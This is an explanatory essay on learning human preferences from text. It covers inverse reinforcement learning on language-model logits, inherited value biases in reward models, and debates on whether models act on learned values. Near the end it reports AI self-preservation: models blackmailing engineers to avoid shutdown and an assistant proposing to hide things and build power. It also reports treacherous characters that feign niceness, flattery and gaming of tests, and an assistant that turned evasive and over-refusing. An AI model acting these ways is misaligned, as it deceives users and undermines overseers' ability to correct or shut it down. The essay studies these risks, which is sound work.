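Someone who accepts Russell's design might say that none of this matters much, because the machine needs the record only for its prior, and each person can then correct that prior. Bang and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They show that combining a model worth r respondents with n real ones, in the right proportion, is equivalent to having n + r respondents. A model worth 23 respondents therefore helps a researcher who has interviewed 20 people, but hardly affects the result for one who has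 interviewed 2,000.

Some people have to do more than others to correct a machine's assumptions about them. Suppose a machine learns from the written record that people choose the cheaper of two options 80% of the time, and gives this as much weight as 24 observed choices. A person who fits this description never has to correct the estimate, but someone who chooses the cheaper option only 20% of the time must make 24 choices just to bring it down to 50%. The people who have to do this are mostly those whom the record describes badly, and they are also the least likely to use the machine.

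Many decisions are made without anyone having the chance to correct a model's predictions. If the bus company uses a model to predict where passengers want to stop, the prediction will be based on the model's training text, without any input from Meena. A bad prior does the most harm in these cases because there is no other evidence to correct it.

Designers can reduce the problem by making the machine less confident about people whom the record covers poorly. In the example, if the machine gave its reading of the record the weight of 4 choices instead of 24, the unusual person could lower the estimate to 50% with 4 choices. Designers can use surveys to find a reasonable weight for each population. If the machine's guesses were worth 49 respondents in one place and 13 in another, a machine designed to account for that difference could request a survey of the village.

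## Has language-model pretraining already made this inference?

Pretraining has made part of the inference. A model that predicts text well has to keep track of what writers and characters want, because people's wants affect what they do and write next. But pretraining does not separate those wants from other influences on a text, such as habit and genre, and it does not produce a reward function for the outcomes people care about.

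Some researchers go further and have proved that next-token training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so every language model already contains a reward function. The proof works, but the reward is for writing particular words.

### Why prediction involves motives

The unfinished sentence "Nora couldn't stand her brother-in-law, so when he asked her the way to the station, she sent him the" probably continues with "wrong". If Nora adored him, "quickest" would be more likely. Grammar allows both words, and knowing about stations doesn't help a model choose between them. It has to infer what Nora wants for her brother-in-law and how someone who wants that would behave.

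In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose half of the characters who give directions in stories are hostile and half are friendly. The hostile ones send people the wrong way 70% of the time and the friendly ones 2% of the time. If a model's predictions don't depend on motive, the best it can do is give "wrong" a probability of 36% in every story. Its average penalty is then 0.65, counting all other words as a single alternative. If its predictions do depend on motive, it can lower the average to 0.35. Training adjusts the model to reduce its penalty, so it tends to develop internal machinery that tracks motives.

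*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this argument in a general form. A writer with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something and writes a text to carry it out. A language model is given only the text, but the same beliefs and desires shape the rest of the document, so a good predictor must infer them from the opening. In a story that Andreas started and an OpenAI model finished, Syd eats Lou's lunch, then refills the lunchbox from a vending machine to keep Lou from noticing.

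To show how this can happen without any labels, Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 unsigned articles. Some of the imaginary authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both. A simple test of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for one type, 89% of the statements the network produced were ones that type believed.

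He also describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network never saw the star ratings, but the activity of one artificial neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Similar effects appear with more general goals. On questions chosen because the most common answer online is false, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% with one full of conspiracy theories.

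These models are primitive by current standards, and Andreas stresses that each experiment covers only a narrow slice of what real people believe and want. He also points out that the encyclopedia network has no consistent beliefs of its own. It can continue an article by any of the three types of author, and it becomes consistent only once the article shows which type is writing. Similarly, a model trained on everyone's writing represents many people's wants, and the text it is given determines which ones affect its output. Anyone extracting "human preferences" from a language model therefore has to specify whose preferences they mean first.

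### Logits as rewards

The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* classifies both pretraining and fine-tuning on sample answers as copying behaviour, and presents reward models as a way to go beyond it. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues obtain inverse reinforcement learning by adding a term to the usual training objective.

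In 2025, two groups argued that the usual objective is already enough. Their argument treats writing as a series of choices. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. A language model gives every possible token an unnormalised score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

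where Q(s,a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all possible tokens a′. This is the formula that Jeon and colleagues used for people's choices, with β set to 1. In reinforcement learning, the same formula describes an agent that usually picks the better actions, and Q(s,a) is then the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a. Anyone who reads the logits in that way can calculate a reward for each token by subtracting the value of what comes afterwards:

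r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At 1 they count in full, and at 0 they don't count at all.

One established method of inverse reinforcement learning searches for the Q-values that make the observed actions most probable. Pretraining solves the same problem, with tokens as the actions and logits as the Q-values. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved this for next-token training in general in *Generalist Reward Models*. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for fine-tuning on sample answers in *Beyond Imitation*, with the discount factor γ set to 1.

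Suppose a farmer ends each diary entry with a line about the weather. After "Rain today:" she writes either "none" or "heavy", and a model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Nothing comes afterwards, so V(s′) is 0 and each word's reward is its logit. The two rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. The diary determines only this difference, so the logits could be 1.39 and 0, or 11.39 and 10.

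For longer texts, the values of the intermediate states cancel out when γ is 1. Li and colleagues show that the total reward for an answer is then the logarithm of its probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Ranking answers to the same prompt by total reward is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them.

### Does the text determine the reward?

The reward for each individual word is much less certain than the reward for a whole answer. Suppose that after "none" the farmer sometimes adds "again" and sometimes stops. If you add 5 to the logits of every token that could follow "none", all the probabilities stay the same. But the value of having written "none" rises by 5, so with γ at 1, the reward for writing "none" falls by 5 and the reward for whatever comes next rises by 5. In general, adding any amount c(s) to all the logits in each state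 s leaves the text unchanged and shifts the reward by

c(s) − γc(s′)

The diary therefore can't show whether she gets her satisfaction from one word or from the next. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) explains that, for a fixed way of behaving, each set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, but the text doesn't determine the Q-values.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless claim in *LC-ERD* that the reward from a language model's logits is unique. They accept that shifts of this kind don't change behaviour, but argue that requiring the model's probabilities to add up to 1 at every step removes the ambiguity. That requirement causes the ambiguity, because making the probabilities add up to 1 means dividing by their sum, which cancels out any amount added equally to every logit. They also call their reward the unique one of minimal size. Always choosing the smallest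 reward would give a single answer, but that rule is an extra assumption, and they don't show that training follows it. There is also no reason to think that the smallest reward reflects what people want.

The two 2025 papers are more cautious. *Beyond Imitation* describes the reward as unique only up to such shifts. Li and colleagues concede that even complete knowledge of the writer's behavior would not be enough to recover the true reward, so they prove only that the extracted reward is good for comparing answers. The shifts cancel in those comparisons if every token counts equally, but they do not fully cancel when later tokens count less, as in the paper's experiments. If each token has 93% of the weight of the one before, adding 5 to all the logits after an answer's first token lowers the answer's score by 0.35, even though the model would write the same text.

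The method also assumes that people write whatever they value, apart from random variation. If a fifth of writers misspell "definitely" in the same way, the method treats the error as a preference and infers that the correct spelling is worth 1.39 more to writers than the misspelling. This is the same kind of explanation as saying that Armstrong and Mindermann's smoker wants exactly what she does.

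### Words and the outcomes behind them

A larger problem would remain even if the reward were unique. Suppose the farmer is living through a drought and desperately wants heavy rain. The extracted reward still puts "none" 1.39 above "heavy", because it hadn't rained and she keeps an honest diary. We can't tell from it which weather she wanted. A reward extracted from obituaries would likewise be high for the word "died".

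The method has no grounding function to connect words with outcomes. Its rewards also depend on how many ways people can express the same thing. Suppose 80% of people would accept an invitation, but they use 20 equally common phrases, each with a probability of 4%. The other 20% all decline in the same words. The reward for the refusal is then log 5, or about 1.61, higher than the reward for any one acceptance phrase, although most people want to come.

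A yes-or-no question can avoid some of this because a single word then expresses a judgment. Li and colleagues point out that some existing systems ask a model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, which is a special case of their formula. Someone could also ask a model whether the farmer would like it to rain. Any current model would very probably answer "Yes", since its training data includes text about droughts and farmers, and perhaps the page where she prays for rain. The model would make the useful inference when it predicted the answer, and the reward formula would only take the logarithm of the resulting probability.

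### What the extracted rewards can do

Li and colleagues' main experiment measured how often the extracted reward picked the better of two answers on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models. Its accuracy averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models that developers had trained on comparisons. Methods that prompted the same language model to judge the answers scored between 44.2% and 64.6%.

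This is a good result for a method that needs no further training, but it isn't a test of pretraining. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so its probabilities partly reflected its developers' idea of a good answer. Li and colleagues also used different discount settings for different tests, which could easily account for a lead of 0.1 points. On RM-Bench, a token's weight fell by 7% at each step until it reached 3% of the first token's weight. In a 300-token answer, the first 49 tokens would have about 65% of the total weight.

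The extracted reward did respond to instructions about whose standards to apply. When the instructions described an academic setting, it picked the preferred answer 77% of the time on academic questions and 53% on entertainment questions. When they described an entertainment setting, those figures were 30% and 72%. This fits Andreas's account, in which the surrounding text determines whose wants the model represents.

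In another experiment, Li and colleagues did use a base model, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to maximise its own extracted reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Since more probable text gets a higher reward, a model that fully maximised the reward would always write the most likely text. This often helps in mathematics, where the most likely answer is frequently right, but it is a bad way to represent people who disagree, because the model would write the majority view every time. The researchers acknowledge that their method could amplify biases the model learned from its training data.

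*Beyond Imitation* deals with a more mundane flaw. A reward based on probability favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −6.9 and a twenty-token answer has one of −13.9. The researchers therefore scored each token by how much more probable it had become during the second half of fine-tuning. When they changed a correct "1.2" to "2.2" in a calculation of overtime pay, the wrong digit got a low score, while the scores of most other tokens hardly changed. The reward located the mistake, but the test used arithmetic, where what people usually write is nearly always what they are trying to write.

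Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a serious weakness in rewards based on probability. They built two kinds of reward model from the same language models and comparisons. The explicit kind adds a small layer that scores an answer from the language model's internal representation of it. The implicit kind scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. The researchers trained both to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four phrases for agreement and four for disagreement.

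Both kinds of model were perfect on the phrases they had seen. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Razin and colleagues explain that making one phrase more probable can make other phrases with the same meaning less probable. In a more realistic test with paraphrased and translated answers, the gap was smaller, with the implicit models scoring 60% and the explicit ones 67%. When the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics and code, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones, by 72% to 62%.

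All of these reward models were trained on comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about what pretraining produces. But the explicit models' success with paraphrases suggests that a language model's internal representation can capture what an answer means, and that the probability of a single phrase leaves out much of this. Logits may therefore be a poor measure of what a model has learned about people.

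### Does explicit inference add anything?

Inferring a reward from a set of examples would be pointless if imitation already extracted everything useful from them. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested this during post-training. They described each answer by eight features, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained a simple classifier to tell example answers from those of the model they were training, and rewarded that model for answers classified as examples.

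A judge compared each new model's answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model's answers in 79.0% of comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 samples. Optimising for the inferred reward after fine-tuning raised this to 85.8%, whereas maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the inferred reward had captured something about how the samples balanced the features. Using the inferred reward without fine-tuning gave only 72.1%, but with 500 samples this did better than fine-tuning alone, by 64.6% to 57.9%.

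Despite the title, language models wrote all the sample answers. GPT-5.1 wrote those behind these figures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The experiment therefore shows that explicit inference can get more out of examples than imitation alone, but not that it recovers what people want. Someone also had to choose the eight features, which suit the style of a chatbot's answers. A reward for outcomes would need other features, such as whether the farmer's crops survived.

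### What models know about moral judgments

Asking a model directly gives a more favourable picture of what it has learned. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The model is now very old, and its training data may have included some of the scenarios, since they came from published research.

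A high correlation can also hide large differences between a model's ratings and people's. If people rate three actions −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the model judges the bad action far more harshly and the good one far more favorably. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025). Averaging people's ratings also hides disagreement among them.

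Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models' decisions with those of Americans in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other dilemmas, they had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The same biases appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

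Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases mainly to the training that turns models into chatbots. This matches the earlier finding that post-training makes models worse at imitating survey respondents. A chatbot may therefore have learned more about people in pretraining than its answers show.

A model could agree perfectly with people's moral judgments without inferring their preferences from their behaviour. People often state these judgments, in advice columns for example, so a model can learn that readers condemn cheating a blind shopkeeper just by reading their verdicts. For Russell's purpose, it doesn't matter much how the model learned this, but it matters more for preferences that people seldom state, such as how much sleep a nurse would give up for higher pay. A model can learn about those only from what people do or reveal unintentionally.

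### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model keeps some of the language model's value biases.

The researchers studied ten leading reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score the possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The questions came in 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing. They then used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

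Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma model's highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" and the Llama model's were variations of "Freedom". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

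Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities the base models gave these words, before any post-training. They also compared larger post-trained models from the two families. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

The researchers tested whether more human judgments would remove the difference by training their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, keeping everything else the same. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With a different collection, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. A pair of reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, although that group's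 training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

Single words are a crude measure of values, and people in different situations would choose different words. But if pretraining reliably recovered what people in general value, models from different companies should agree more closely than they do. The models may have learned from different mixtures of text, or learned different things from similar text. The companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell which.

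These leanings can affect the finished assistant in two ways. Besides shaping the reward model, the base model serves as a starting point for the assistant's own training. In the standard method, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(β × its reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior. If the base model is three times as likely to write "love" as "freedom", the reward has to favour "freedom" by a factor of three just to make them equally likely. If the reward model has inherited the same leaning towards "love", it will not supply that correction.

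### What pretraining leaves undone

Bayes' rule also helps separate what pretraining has done from what it hasn't. To predict text, a model needs something close to both a likelihood and a prior for people's wants. Given twenty pages of the farmer's diary, it will predict the next page partly from what those pages reveal about her. Russell's proposal depends on this ability, which nobody knew how to program by hand.

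Training improves a language model's account of people only where the improvement changes its predictions. If two explanations of a diary predict the same words, training does not favor the true one. The model's prior also reflects the skew of its training text. Pretraining cannot correct this skew, because a model that gave underrepresented people their proper weight would predict that text less accurately.

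Someone still has to turn the model's knowledge into preferences over outcomes. An engineer building a machine to manage the farmer's water supply has to ask the model about her, decide whether to trust her complaints about the cost of water, and find out how much money she would give up for a greener field. If her diary never mentions that trade-off, the model can still estimate it based on other farmers, but the machine should treat the estimate as a first guess and check it with her.

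## Does a model that has learned human preferences act on them?

A model can learn to predict what people want without trying to bring it about. Further training can make it act on that knowledge, and most current assistants do behave as though they want to help. Researchers disagree about why they do this and whether they would continue with more power and less supervision.

A model can know a person's preference, share it, or serve it. For example, suppose a town councillor named Ines wants to be mayor and has an AI system running her campaign office. The model was trained on thousands of accounts of ambition, from *Macbeth* to the letters of clerks seeking promotion. It knows her preference if it can predict that she will skip her sister's wedding for a televised debate. It shares the preference if it has become ambitious itself and tries to get control of the campaign's budget and passwords.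 It serves the preference if it wants Ines to get what she wants and writes her speeches for that reason.

We can't tell from the speeches which of these is true. An ambitious assistant would also write good speeches, because campaigns replace assistants that write bad ones. So would a model that had no goals and only produced the text that usually follows a request to a good speechwriter.

Sharing a person's wants is sometimes harmless. Ines would also like the town's bridge repaired, and if the model comes to want that too, one repair satisfies them both. But if the model came to want to be mayor, it would compete with her, because the town can have only one. The danger lies mainly in wants that refer to whoever has them, such as wanting power for oneself or wanting to survive. Serving a person's wants can also cause harm, since an assistant that cared only about Ines might forge her rival's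 medical records. Russell's machine is supposed to count the rival's preferences as well.

### Russell's objection to imitation

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, argues that language models probably come to share human goals as a side effect of learning to write. Every word a person writes is a decision guided by larger goals, such as selling a product, winning high public office or persuading somebody to marry them. A system that learns to imitate these decisions can be expected to learn the goals too. Russell compares the goals to "modes". A multilingual model keeps French apart from German even when its training text mixes the two, and it might likewise learn an office-seeking mode and a marriage-seeking mode. When something in a conversation switches a mode on, the model tends to choose its words to achieve that goal.

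His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose over pages of conversation that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried and failed to change the subject to garden rakes.

In a CNN interview that May, Russell said that the people who wrote the training text had purposes, so the natural result of imitating them is "an entity with similar kinds of goals". He was a little more cautious at the hearing, where he said that nobody knows what language models' objectives are, but that the models "probably absorb all-too-human goals", according to the transcript in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation*.

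This may sound odd from someone who wants machines to learn from everything people have written. The difference lies in what the machine does with the text. A machine of the kind Russell proposes would choose the action a that maximises

Σ E[Rᵢ(outcome of a) | text]

where the sum runs over people, Rᵢ is person i's reward function, and E[… | text] is the machine's best estimate after reading. A base model instead produces the next word w with probability

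P(w | text so far)

Reading a politician's memoir improves the first machine's estimate of what Ines wants, but it can't make the machine want to be mayor, because the sum has no term for the machine's own wants. The base model's formula has no term for anyone's wants, and training on the memoir only makes ambitious words more likely in similar contexts, whoever is supposed to be speaking.

Russell told CNN that building his kind of machine would mean developing AI all over again on a different foundation. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on it.

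The evidence for modes is stronger than the evidence for lasting goals. Russell himself points out that a model's acquired goals need not be consistent, so it might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A system whose goals change with the conversation would struggle to carry out a long plan. But AI agents now work on single tasks for many hours, which gives a bad mode more time to do damage. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that narrow training can bring out a bad character across many subjects.

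The record also contains the writing of nurses, private secretaries and conscientious speechwriters. Post-training is meant to bring out a character like theirs. If it succeeds, the model has absorbed the human goal of helping. But human helpers also want things for themselves. The secretary who drafts Ines's letters may be hoping for a job at the town hall, and a faithful imitation of the secretary could include that hope.

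### Is it good news that models understand human values?

In *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), written before chatbots worked well, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a cautious case that ordinary progress in machine learning might produce a system with human values without anyone solving alignment first. He began with the difficulty of locating those values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything she did, so it must contain her values in some form, but nobody could find them among the molecules or tell a machine to promote them. Useful knowledge of her values therefore requires a way to identify them within the model.

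Neural networks may make it easier to point a system at the human values it has learned. Wentworth noted that networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for trees. He attributed this to "tree" being a natural summary, which keeps the information that is relevant far from the tree and discards details such as the position of each cell. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values. He has since become more confident that the things people care about have such representations, but less sure that values themselves do.

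The next step is to train the system on data about what people want, and such data is always a proxy. Suppose raters with a weakness for flattery score the model's advice to Ines. A model that tracked her real interests would match 90% of the ratings, and one that tracked what the raters like would match 92%. Over 100 ratings the difference is about two, which noise can easily hide, so the model may use the representation of her interests that it already has. Over a million ratings the difference is 20,000, and training will push the model towards flattery.

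Wentworth's hope depends on data good enough to suggest human values but too poor to reveal the raters' habits, and he admitted that such data might not exist. He thought the most likely failure was a system that training had shaped to look right. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the simple representation of human values exists, and at about 10% overall in the short term. Despite these low odds, he thought the path at least as promising as many elaborate proposals, including variants of inverse reinforcement learning.

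Three years later, GPT-4 could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly, and people began to argue about what this showed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They often used examples of wishes gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a genie that got someone's mother out of a building by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron.

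Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify a function that judged outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and to make a machine care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 had nearly completed the first task, but he did not claim that it cared about maximising such a function. He was claiming more than that GPT-4 understood people, because a machine that understood people might still lie or stay silent, while anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer.

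Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it preferred. The complexity of human values mattered, in his view, because complex values are harder to build into a machine's preferences than simple ones, however well the machine can describe them. Soares similarly thought that most of the problem lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

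Soares also doubted that everyday moral competence was an adequate target. A powerful optimiser searches for extreme cases, and some of those will look good to people without being good. A machine uncertain whether it was meant to pursue Ines's interests or her approval could test this by devising a plan that would delight her at first but ruin her within days. If her initial enthusiasm earned the reward, the machine would infer that it was meant to pursue her approval.

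Rob Bensinger, then also at MIRI, compared telling a machine to ask GPT-4 what is good, which a programmer could now do in one line, to telling it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Programmers could always have done the latter, and nobody thought it solved the problem. Another participant objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the machine's own thinking. That makes the advice better, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to follow it.

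Bensinger also argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. If the campaign model believes that voters love parking charges, its forecasts will fail and training will correct it. But its forecasts will be no worse if it cares more about its own position than about Ines.

One critic pointed out that developers can punish bad behaviour during training. Bensinger answered that training acts on behaviour, and a machine with an unrelated goal may behave perfectly because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal. It would then earn the same score as a devoted assistant.

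If the scores can't separate the two, something else must determine which one training produces, most likely the state of the model when post-training begins. Much of the more recent argument has been about that state.

### What pretraining contributes to a model's motives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, thinks imitation is the main reason language models have been fairly nice. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes pretraining as a strange process that turns observations directly into behaviour. Training on text where the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. People don't work like this, since someone who sees a person they despise take up skateboarding may become less likely to skateboard.

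Byrnes asks the reader to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn what Ahmed wants and what queuing leads to, but this gives you no reason to queue unless you already like ice cream. Hunters know what animals want and use that knowledge to kill them. A system that got its goals from a reward signal rather than imitation would learn about people in this way, and Byrnes expects that by default it would treat them as resources to exploit.

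This is very close to Russell's remark that criminologists do not become criminals. Russell finds it reassuring because his machine already has the goal of helping people, so it can learn about their vices without adopting them. But Byrnes finds it alarming because nobody has given such a machine that goal, and it won't adopt people's virtues either. Russell also compares imitation with a machine built to serve people, which makes imitation look dangerous. Byrnes thinks it looks fairly safe compared with a ruthless machine, which is the only one of the two that anybody currently knows how to build.

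Byrnes thinks that current models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation. In his example, which uses invented figures, an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a hard mathematical proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and all later training raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, while later training multiplies it by 300. On this view, post-training mostly selects among patterns the model learned in pretraining.

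That selection misses treacherous characters that act nice. Suppose 60% of the characters a base model can play are nice and stay nice, 3% are nice until they see an opportunity for treachery, and 37% are rude or incoherent. If raters reject the rude and incoherent ones, about 95% of the remaining characters will be reliably nice and 5% will be treacherous. The result looks far better, but there are still 20 reliable characters for every treacherous one, because raters can't tell the two kinds apart. Byrnes expects the ratio to get worse when developers train models on tasks with checkable results, such as making a program pass its tests, because this training rewards success however the model achieves it.

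He has since argued that a system that kept learning for a very long time without human input would gradually dilute what it took from human writing. Its goals would then come from whatever measure of success guided the learning. Some who debated this with him thought a good character would more likely than not survive, since people also learn to pursue their aims more effectively and often notice when a project has drifted from what they care about. Nobody has run such a system long enough to find out.

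Yudkowsky and Soares are also more pessimistic about imitation. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that a much more capable system would satisfy those drives in ways that never came up in training and don't involve human beings. An assistant that seemed devoted to Ines might have been pursuing something only loosely connected with her, such as a certain kind of message from a satisfied user.

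The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before joining Anthropic. He accepts that a model can know what honesty means without being honest, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives. Evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas language models learn the concepts of helpfulness and honesty near the start of their training. He also complains that pessimists count the misbehavior of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard without counting the rarity of such cases as evidence that it is easy.

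Carlsmith concedes that AI motives may well still be alien, but his main argument is that safety doesn't require getting them exactly right. If Ines planned to hand the town over to her assistant permanently, a small flaw in its values could be disastrous. But if she only needs it to follow instructions and refuse to steal passwords, it can have some odd tastes, and even some ambition, as long as its aversion to stealing is strong enough. Similarly, an image classifier can sort photographs reliably without seeing cats the way people do.

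This is a much easier standard to meet, and it fits the present evidence, which is mostly about what models do and refuse to do. But it depends entirely on models continuing to refuse in situations that training did not cover. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when they have strange drives.

### Asking a model to do what is best for humanity

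Anthropic researchers tried something close to Barnett's suggestion in the year he made it. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's own idea of what is good for people could replace a list of rules.

The researchers generated 97,706 questions meant to draw out bad attitudes from an assistant, such as a desire for power or self-preservation, and had a model write two answers to each. A base model with 175 billion parameters then chose the better answer. Its instructions used nine wordings of one idea, such as asking which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train an assistant. Because the base model had received no post-training, its judgments about what was good for humanity came from pretraining, apart from a few examples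 in its prompt.

The largest reward model trained this way recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its training included no examples labelled as harmful. Smaller models were much worse at spotting most of the subtler attitudes, and the researchers found the principle effective for these only at 175 billion parameters.

One test question was what the assistant would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. An assistant trained on a more conventional set of principles suggested hiding the thing, making alliances and building up its power. The assistant trained on a principle about the good of humanity answered that its role was to serve people, not to ensure its own survival.

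A reward model trained only on the humanity principle did not keep the assistant helpful. After about 250 steps of training, the assistant became evasive and started referring people to human experts. Adding human ratings of helpfulness fixed this, and the resulting assistant was nearly as helpful and harmless as the conventional one.

The experiment measured what assistants say. One item asked whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals, and the right answer was "No". A devoted assistant would give that answer, but so would an ambitious one that was sensible enough to hide its ambition. Kundu and colleagues do not assume that their models have desires, and they warn that more capable systems may learn to hide objectives that differ from the ones they state.

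They also call it a "potentially huge problem" that the method lets the model decide what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the mix of pretraining text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the system is in use. If few people have written about Ines's town, the assistant's idea of what is good for it will come from writing about other towns. More specific principles give developers finer control, but developers then have to decide what to put in them.

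### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has since moved towards long explanations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document describes the accumulated human record of culture, history, philosophy and practice as a much better ethical resource than anything Anthropic could write. It relies on Claude having access to that record through its training.

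Russell treats the record as evidence about what people want. The constitution gives it a larger role by also asking Claude to draw its own values from it, so that Claude shares human values as well as serving them. The values it asks Claude to share, such as honesty and care for others, are mostly harmless, like the wish for a repaired bridge. It also asks Claude to suspect its own reasoning if that reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people hold. This is a sensible protection against clever arguments for terrible acts, but it would have made an assistant in 1750 slow to condemn slavery.

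Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority, for now, to not undermining human oversight, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing. Russell wanted a machine that would accept correction because it was unsure of people's preferences. Anthropic's approach recovers some of that benefit, but Claude is supposed to accept correction even when it feels sure.

Experiments can test whether such documents change behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) reports blackmail rates as high as 96% in older models.

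Training on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the good answers so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. The situations were the same, so the explanations must have accounted for most of the improvement.

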